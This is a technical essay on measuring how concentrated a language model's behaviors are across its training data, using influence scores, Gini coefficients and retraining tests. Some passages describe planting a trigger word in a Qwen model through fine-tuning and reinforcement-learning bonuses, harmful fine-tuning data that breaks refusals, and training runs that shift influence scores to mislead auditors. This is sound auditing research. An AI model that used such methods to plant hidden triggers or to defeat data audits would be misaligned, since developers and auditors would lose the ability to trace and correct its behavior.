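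Noise can also hide concentration, because estimation errors lower a high Gini coefficient. Suppose fifty of 100,000 examples have a score of 1 and the others have no effect. The Gini coefficient of the absolute scores is 0.9995, but it falls to 0.45 if estimation adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the others' scores. Errors raise a low Gini, however. If every example had a true score of 1 and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the Gini would be 0.27 instead of 0.

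A second training run can remove much of this distortion. Let $s_i$ and $s_i'$ be the scores of example *i* in the two runs. If their errors are independent, the errors cancel on average in the product $s_i s_i'$, whereas they accumulate in $s_i^2$. A corrected effective number is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)\left(\sum_i s_i'\right)}{\sum_i s_i s_i'}.$$

With the fifty examples, this is usually between 45 and 55, while the effective number for the absolute scores is about 12,000. The correction works only when the net total is well away from zero, so it fails when real proponents and opponents nearly cancel. It also can't remove errors that both runs share, such as those from a poor approximation of the curvature.

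### Choices in computing the scores

**Cosine similarity or dot product.** The dot product of two gradients is their cosine similarity multiplied by both their lengths. For a given behavior, only the length of the training example's gradient varies. If that length is unrelated to the cosine, and CV is the coefficient of variation, then

$$1 + \mathrm{CV}^2_{\text{dot}} = \left(1 + \mathrm{CV}^2_{\text{length}}\right)\left(1 + \mathrm{CV}^2_{\text{cosine}}\right).$$

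The effective number is *n* divided by 1 + CV², so switching to cosines multiplies it by $1 + \mathrm{CV}^2_{\text{length}}$. If the standard deviation of the lengths equals their mean, the effective number doubles, even though the model and data are the same.

The effect can reverse if the best-aligned examples have small gradients. Normalizing can also push odd examples to the top of the ranking. When Sindlinger and colleagues searched for the training sentences behind facts that a small model had learned from Wikipedia, 22 percent of the top-ten results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalization, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short sentence.

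**Damping.** Suppose a behavior depends equally on two directions in parameter space. Nine examples each pull the parameters with strength 1 in the first direction, which has curvature 1, and a tenth pulls with strength 0.1 in the second, which has curvature 0.001. Dividing each pull by its curvature gives the nine a score of 1 each and the tenth a score of 100, or 92 percent of the total. Damping adds a constant to each curvature before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the tenth example's share falls to about half, and with 0.1 it falls to 11 percent.

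Damping lowers concentration here because the dominant example pulls in a flat direction. If it pulled in the sharply curved direction and the other examples pulled in the flat one, damping would raise its share. Researchers have no standard damping value. Dagli and colleagues used 0.1 in one experiment and 0.00001 in another for the same gradient method, though with different approximations of the curvature.

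**Projection.** To save memory, many methods use random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) estimates that compressing to *d* numbers adds an error of about $1/\sqrt d$ to each cosine. For *d* = 128 the error is about 0.09, roughly as large as the signal in that study.

Keeping 65,536 numbers reduces the error to 0.004, which is accurate enough to rank examples but not to compute a Gini coefficient. Suppose fifty of 100,000 examples have a true cosine of 0.3 and the rest have zero. The fifty are easy to identify, because their scores are more than 70 standard deviations above the noise. But the Gini of the absolute values is 0.44 when it should be almost 1, because the errors of the other 99,950 examples add up to far more than the fifty real scores.

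### Choosing what to count

Scoring a random sample tends to understate concentration when the tail is heavy, but researchers don't always sample at random. Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million sentences at a time. For grammatical patterns, they kept the same proportion of relevant sentences as in the full corpus, but for each fact, they added all the relevant sentences to a fixed sample of other text.

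A sample that keeps the proportion of relevant sentences the same as in the full training data preserves the Gini coefficient, unless the tail is heavy, but shrinks the effective number. If the sample instead includes all the relevant sentences, it preserves the effective number but lowers the Gini, because most of the irrelevant text is missing.

The Gini also depends on the unit being scored. Suppose two documents have 100 and 900 tokens, and every token has the same score. The Gini is 0 across tokens but 0.40 across documents if each document's score is the sum of its token scores, entirely because one document is longer. The same problem can arise when long examples are cut into pieces and the scores are added up, as Dagli and colleagues did for some experiments, because a conversation with four pieces has four scores to add. Equal-length sequences avoid this problem but can split one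 document across several units.

For non-negative scores, merging units never raises the effective number, because the square of a sum is at least the sum of the squares. The sensible unit is whatever the developer would remove. An index over tokens is of little use to a developer who can only drop whole licensed sources. A developer who edits individual replies may need a score for each sentence.

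### Averaging over many queries

An auditor usually tests a behavior with many prompts. They can compute an index for each prompt and average the indices, or average the scores first and compute one index. Here are four training examples and two refusals.

| Behavior | Scores of the four examples | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with forgery | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
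| Refusing to help with malware | 1, 9, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Average of the two | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 2.8 |

Each refusal depends mainly on one example, but refusal in general depends on two. An auditor should compute the index before averaging to learn how fragile a typical refusal is, and average the scores first to learn how many examples support refusal as a whole.

If scores are non-negative and every prompt's scores have the same total, the Gini of the averaged scores is never higher than the average of the prompts' Ginis. This is because the Gini is then proportional to the sum of the absolute differences between scores, and differences in opposite directions cancel when the scores are averaged. When the totals are unequal, a prompt with a large total can dominate the averaged scores and make their Gini higher. For example, scores of 100, 0, 0 and 0 for one prompt and 1, 1, 1 and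 1 for another have Ginis of 0.75 and 0, which average 0.38, but the averaged scores have a Gini of 0.72. Long refusals often have larger totals than short ones because their log-probabilities add up over more tokens, so it makes sense to scale every prompt's scores to the same total before averaging.

Averaging signed scores across prompts also reduces noise, which can raise the index. In the case with fifty real scores and errors of 0.01, the same fifty examples might support the refusal on 100 prompts, with errors that are independent across prompts. Averaging would then cut the errors to 0.001 and raise the Gini of the absolute values from 0.45 to 0.64.

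### Copies and substitutes

Near-copies lower one another's scores even when the model has learned their content thoroughly. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* by retraining, without gradient approximations. They took 1,000 question-and-answer pairs with no deliberate copies, and another 100 with four near-copies each, made by replacing one token of the answer. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the data.

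For each example, the researchers compared the loss of models trained on it with the loss of models trained without it. The difference in loss on the example itself is its self-influence. They also asked the models the questions and used BLEU to measure how closely the replies matched the original answers. BLEU scores word overlap and reaches 1 for an exact match.

| Average | Unique examples | Examples with near-copies |
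|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Match between reply and true answer (BLEU) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Highest influence divided by second highest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The models reproduced the copied answers far better, yet each copied example had only about a third as much self-influence. This is expected, because when a model's random half leaves out one version, there is a 94 percent chance that it includes at least one of the other four.

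An index of influence on one of these answers would therefore show more concentration for the unique examples, which the models barely reproduced, than for the copied ones. The last row of the table suggests that a top score with a close runner-up may indicate a near-copy. Meeus and colleagues tested this on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the smallest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680 and was influenced by 0.6681 by another image, which was a near-duplicate.

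Gradient methods also have trouble with exact copies. In the experiment where Dagli and colleagues added 100 copies each of some mathematics problems to the training data, they also tested LoGRA, a method that compares compressed gradients. One of their models had trained on 45 copied problems, and the researchers checked one copy of each. That copy scored in the top 0.2 percent for 15 problems, close to zero for 18, and in the bottom 0.2 percent for 12. The scores in this last group were large negative values, as if training on the problem had made the model worse at it.

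Other text can substitute for removed training examples even when it doesn't copy them. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence from Wikipedia that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with sentences mentioning only one part if that part was rare, then trained a new model on the remaining text. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in the text, the original model got about 660 right. The new model got 261 of these wrong but still got the other 60 percent or so right, along with about 158 facts that the original had missed.

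Some of the answers that remain correct may be good guesses, since a model can learn which capitals are common answers without learning which country each belongs to. Either way, a model can often answer correctly without the sentences that state the fact, so an audit that scores only those sentences would miss much of what supports the behavior.

### Removing an example also changes the curvature

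Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting an example while holding the curvature of the loss fixed. But the example contributed to that curvature, which limits how far the parameters move. After the deletion, the remaining examples can move the parameters further, so influence functions tend to understate the effect.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by recalculating the curvature without each example in turn. For simple models such as linear and logistic regression, the correction is just

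$$s_i^{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{s_i}{1 - h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. In the earlier sample of five numbers, each point has a leverage of 0.2. The formula for influence predicted that deleting the 11 would lower the mean by 1.2, and dividing by 0.8 gives the correct 1.5.

The correction is tiny when examples far outnumber parameters. In an ordinary linear regression, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so with half as many parameters as examples, a typical score is about half as large as it should be. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested logistic regressions on images, emails and sound recordings, removing 0.1 to 5 percent of the training data at a time. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effects, while the rescaled version came close to the effects measured by retraining. In a dataset with more features than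 examples, the ordinary version became accurate only with strong regularization, which penalizes large parameters and also limits leverage.

Rescaling changes a scale-invariant index only when leverage varies across examples, because with equal leverage every score is multiplied by the same number. Two examples with equal influence scores but leverages of 0.1 and 0.9 have rescaled scores in a ratio of 1 to 9. If the highest-scoring examples also have the highest leverage, ordinary scores understate concentration, and planted examples could be among them. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabeled image to a training set, ordinary influence functions underestimated its effect on the prediction for that same image.

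Rescaling still adds up individual effects, so it can't account for groups of near-copies. Under the formula from Hu and colleagues, removing ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each has 91 times the effect of removing one, but adding the rescaled scores gives only ten times. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a limit on the error of their method, but it grows with the square of the number of examples removed and with the overlap between them. For these copies, their proof applies only to removing five or fewer.

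These experiments used simple classifiers on fixed features. The problem should be worst when a developer fine-tunes all the weights of a language model, but the simple leverage formula doesn't apply in that case.

### Do the scores predict retraining?

The usual test of attribution scores is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher retrains the model on *K* random subsets of the data, $S_1, \ldots, S_K$, and measures the behavior $f_j$ of each retrained model. The LDS is the rank correlation between these results and the sums of the scores in each subset:

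$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big( (f_1, \ldots, f_K),\ \big(\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_1} s_i,\ \ldots,\ \sum_{i \in S_K} s_i\big)\Big).$$

A perfect prediction of the order gives 1, and unrelated scores give about 0. Researchers usually average the result over many queries.

Dagli and colleagues report correlations between 0.158 and 0.179 for STRIDE on their four pretrained models, using 256 subsets and 500 queries. The best competing method that could run reached 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models. A correlation of 0.17 means that the scores account for about 3 percent of the variation in rank. Some of the shortfall comes from randomness in retraining, which limits the correlation any method can reach. Still, the published Gini coefficients above 0.98 were calculated from these scores.

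STRIDE's LDS was much higher on the safety dataset SafeRLHF, at 0.40, but the evidence is weaker because the paper reports only five subsets for that test. With five subsets, the rank correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging over 500 queries reduces this little if the same five retrained models are used for every query.

Dagli and colleagues also trained the models for one step on the highest-scoring examples and checked whether this raised a query's log-probability more than one step on random examples did. Their printed formula gives negative values in ten of twelve comparisons, which means the log-probability rose less with the highest-scoring examples. They interpret these values as success, so either the formula's sign or their interpretation is wrong. All the differences were small, at most 0.0125 per token.

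Even a high LDS would not validate a concentration index. If every subset has the same size, adding a constant to every score raises all the sums equally and leaves their order unchanged. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 therefore have the same LDS as scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, but the first list has a Gini of 0.8 and the second 0.4. To check an index, a researcher has to compare the predicted size of an effect with its size after retraining, ideally for groups from several parts of the ranking.

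Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring sentences contain the grammatical pattern they supposedly taught the model. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed all the sentences they could find with a given pattern, and trained again. Removing negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86 to 54 percent, close to guessing. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each test item contained the pattern.

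The best methods reached 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars," but at most 51 percent for negative polarity items and 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself." For facts, the best results were 35 percent in one corpus and 26 percent in Wikipedia. A keyword search always found the right sentences for reflexives. Many sentences without the pattern were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself." Counting only exact matches would therefore make the evidence for a pattern look more concentrated than it is.

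How well influence methods trace harmful answers to harmful training data depends heavily on how rare that data is. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. When half the data was harmful, the example ranked most influential for a harmful answer was itself harmful 92.5 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the method. When 8 percent was harmful, the rate fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 percent, no better than picking at random. Comparing the model's internal activity found a harmful example about 98 percent of the time in both cases, though perhaps only because the examples resembled the answer.

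The influence methods were older approximations, applied to small add-on modules instead of the full model. But the harmful examples were clearly responsible for the broken refusals, since the mixed data raised the model's rate of harmful answers from under 1 percent to 90 percent and harmless data alone did not have this effect. The methods still missed those examples in the case most like a real audit, where harmful examples are rare.

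Influence scores can differ between training runs even when only the order of the data changes. Panda and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier twice, swapping only the order of two images. One of these images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second.

An index from a single run can therefore show concentration that disappears over many runs. Suppose each of 100 examples has a one-in-ten chance of affecting any given run, and those that do have equal effects. In a typical run, about ten examples account for the entire score, and the Gini is about 0.9. When the scores are averaged over many runs, they are nearly equal and the Gini is close to 0. The single-run figure describes the model that a developer deploys. An auditor who wants to know whether deleting certain examples will fix the next model needs the average, which shows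 how much each example can be expected to matter after retraining.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, called rollouts, and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. The rollouts are the training examples, so attribution means finding the ones that taught the model a behavior. Nautiyal tested this by planting a behavior in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

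Ten ordinary fine-tuning examples began teaching the model to produce the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz." Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement steps, about half the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing the word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted rollouts reduced the share of test prompts on which the model produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. In one of the three runs, the model still produced the word on about 65 percent of prompts after retraining without the boosted rollouts, presumably because of the ten initial examples.

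Three attribution methods found the boosted rollouts at more than four times the rate expected by chance. Ranking training steps by gradient size uses no information about the behavior, but it also found them at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate, and it matched or beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. If all of them earn the same reward, their gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made rewards differ, which produced nonzero gradients. Within the early window of steps where training had an effect, every method performed close to chance. A Gini coefficient over all the rollouts would also be high, but mostly because large gradients were common in some periods of training and rare in others.

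Scoring each rollout separately did not give stable results. Nautiyal compared new answers from partly trained models and adjusted for each answer's fluency, because answers without the planted word had become unusual for the model. Gradient direction ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it 49, 62 and 63 percent of the time in the three runs, where chance is 50 percent. On a fresh set of answers from the second model, the rate fell from 62 to 53 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance.

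One signal did appear in all three runs. The gradient of the planted word's tokens aligned with a target built from places where the word occurred in real answers, with average cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. In a whole rollout, the gradients of the other words outweigh it. Scoring tokens may therefore work better than scoring rollouts, at least for a behavior that consists of one unusual word. A refusal or a flattering tone is spread across an entire answer, and Nautiyal did not test whether the signal can be detected in such cases.

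### Scores that someone has a reason to change

Influence scores may also be distorted deliberately. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) show for simple image classifiers that whoever trains a model can shift its influence scores with little loss of accuracy. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) find that one participant in shared training can inflate its own measured contribution. In the first case, the distortion is in the trained model, so an auditor who recalculates the scores from that model will get the same misleading values. An auditor who retrains the model on the same data has a much stronger check.
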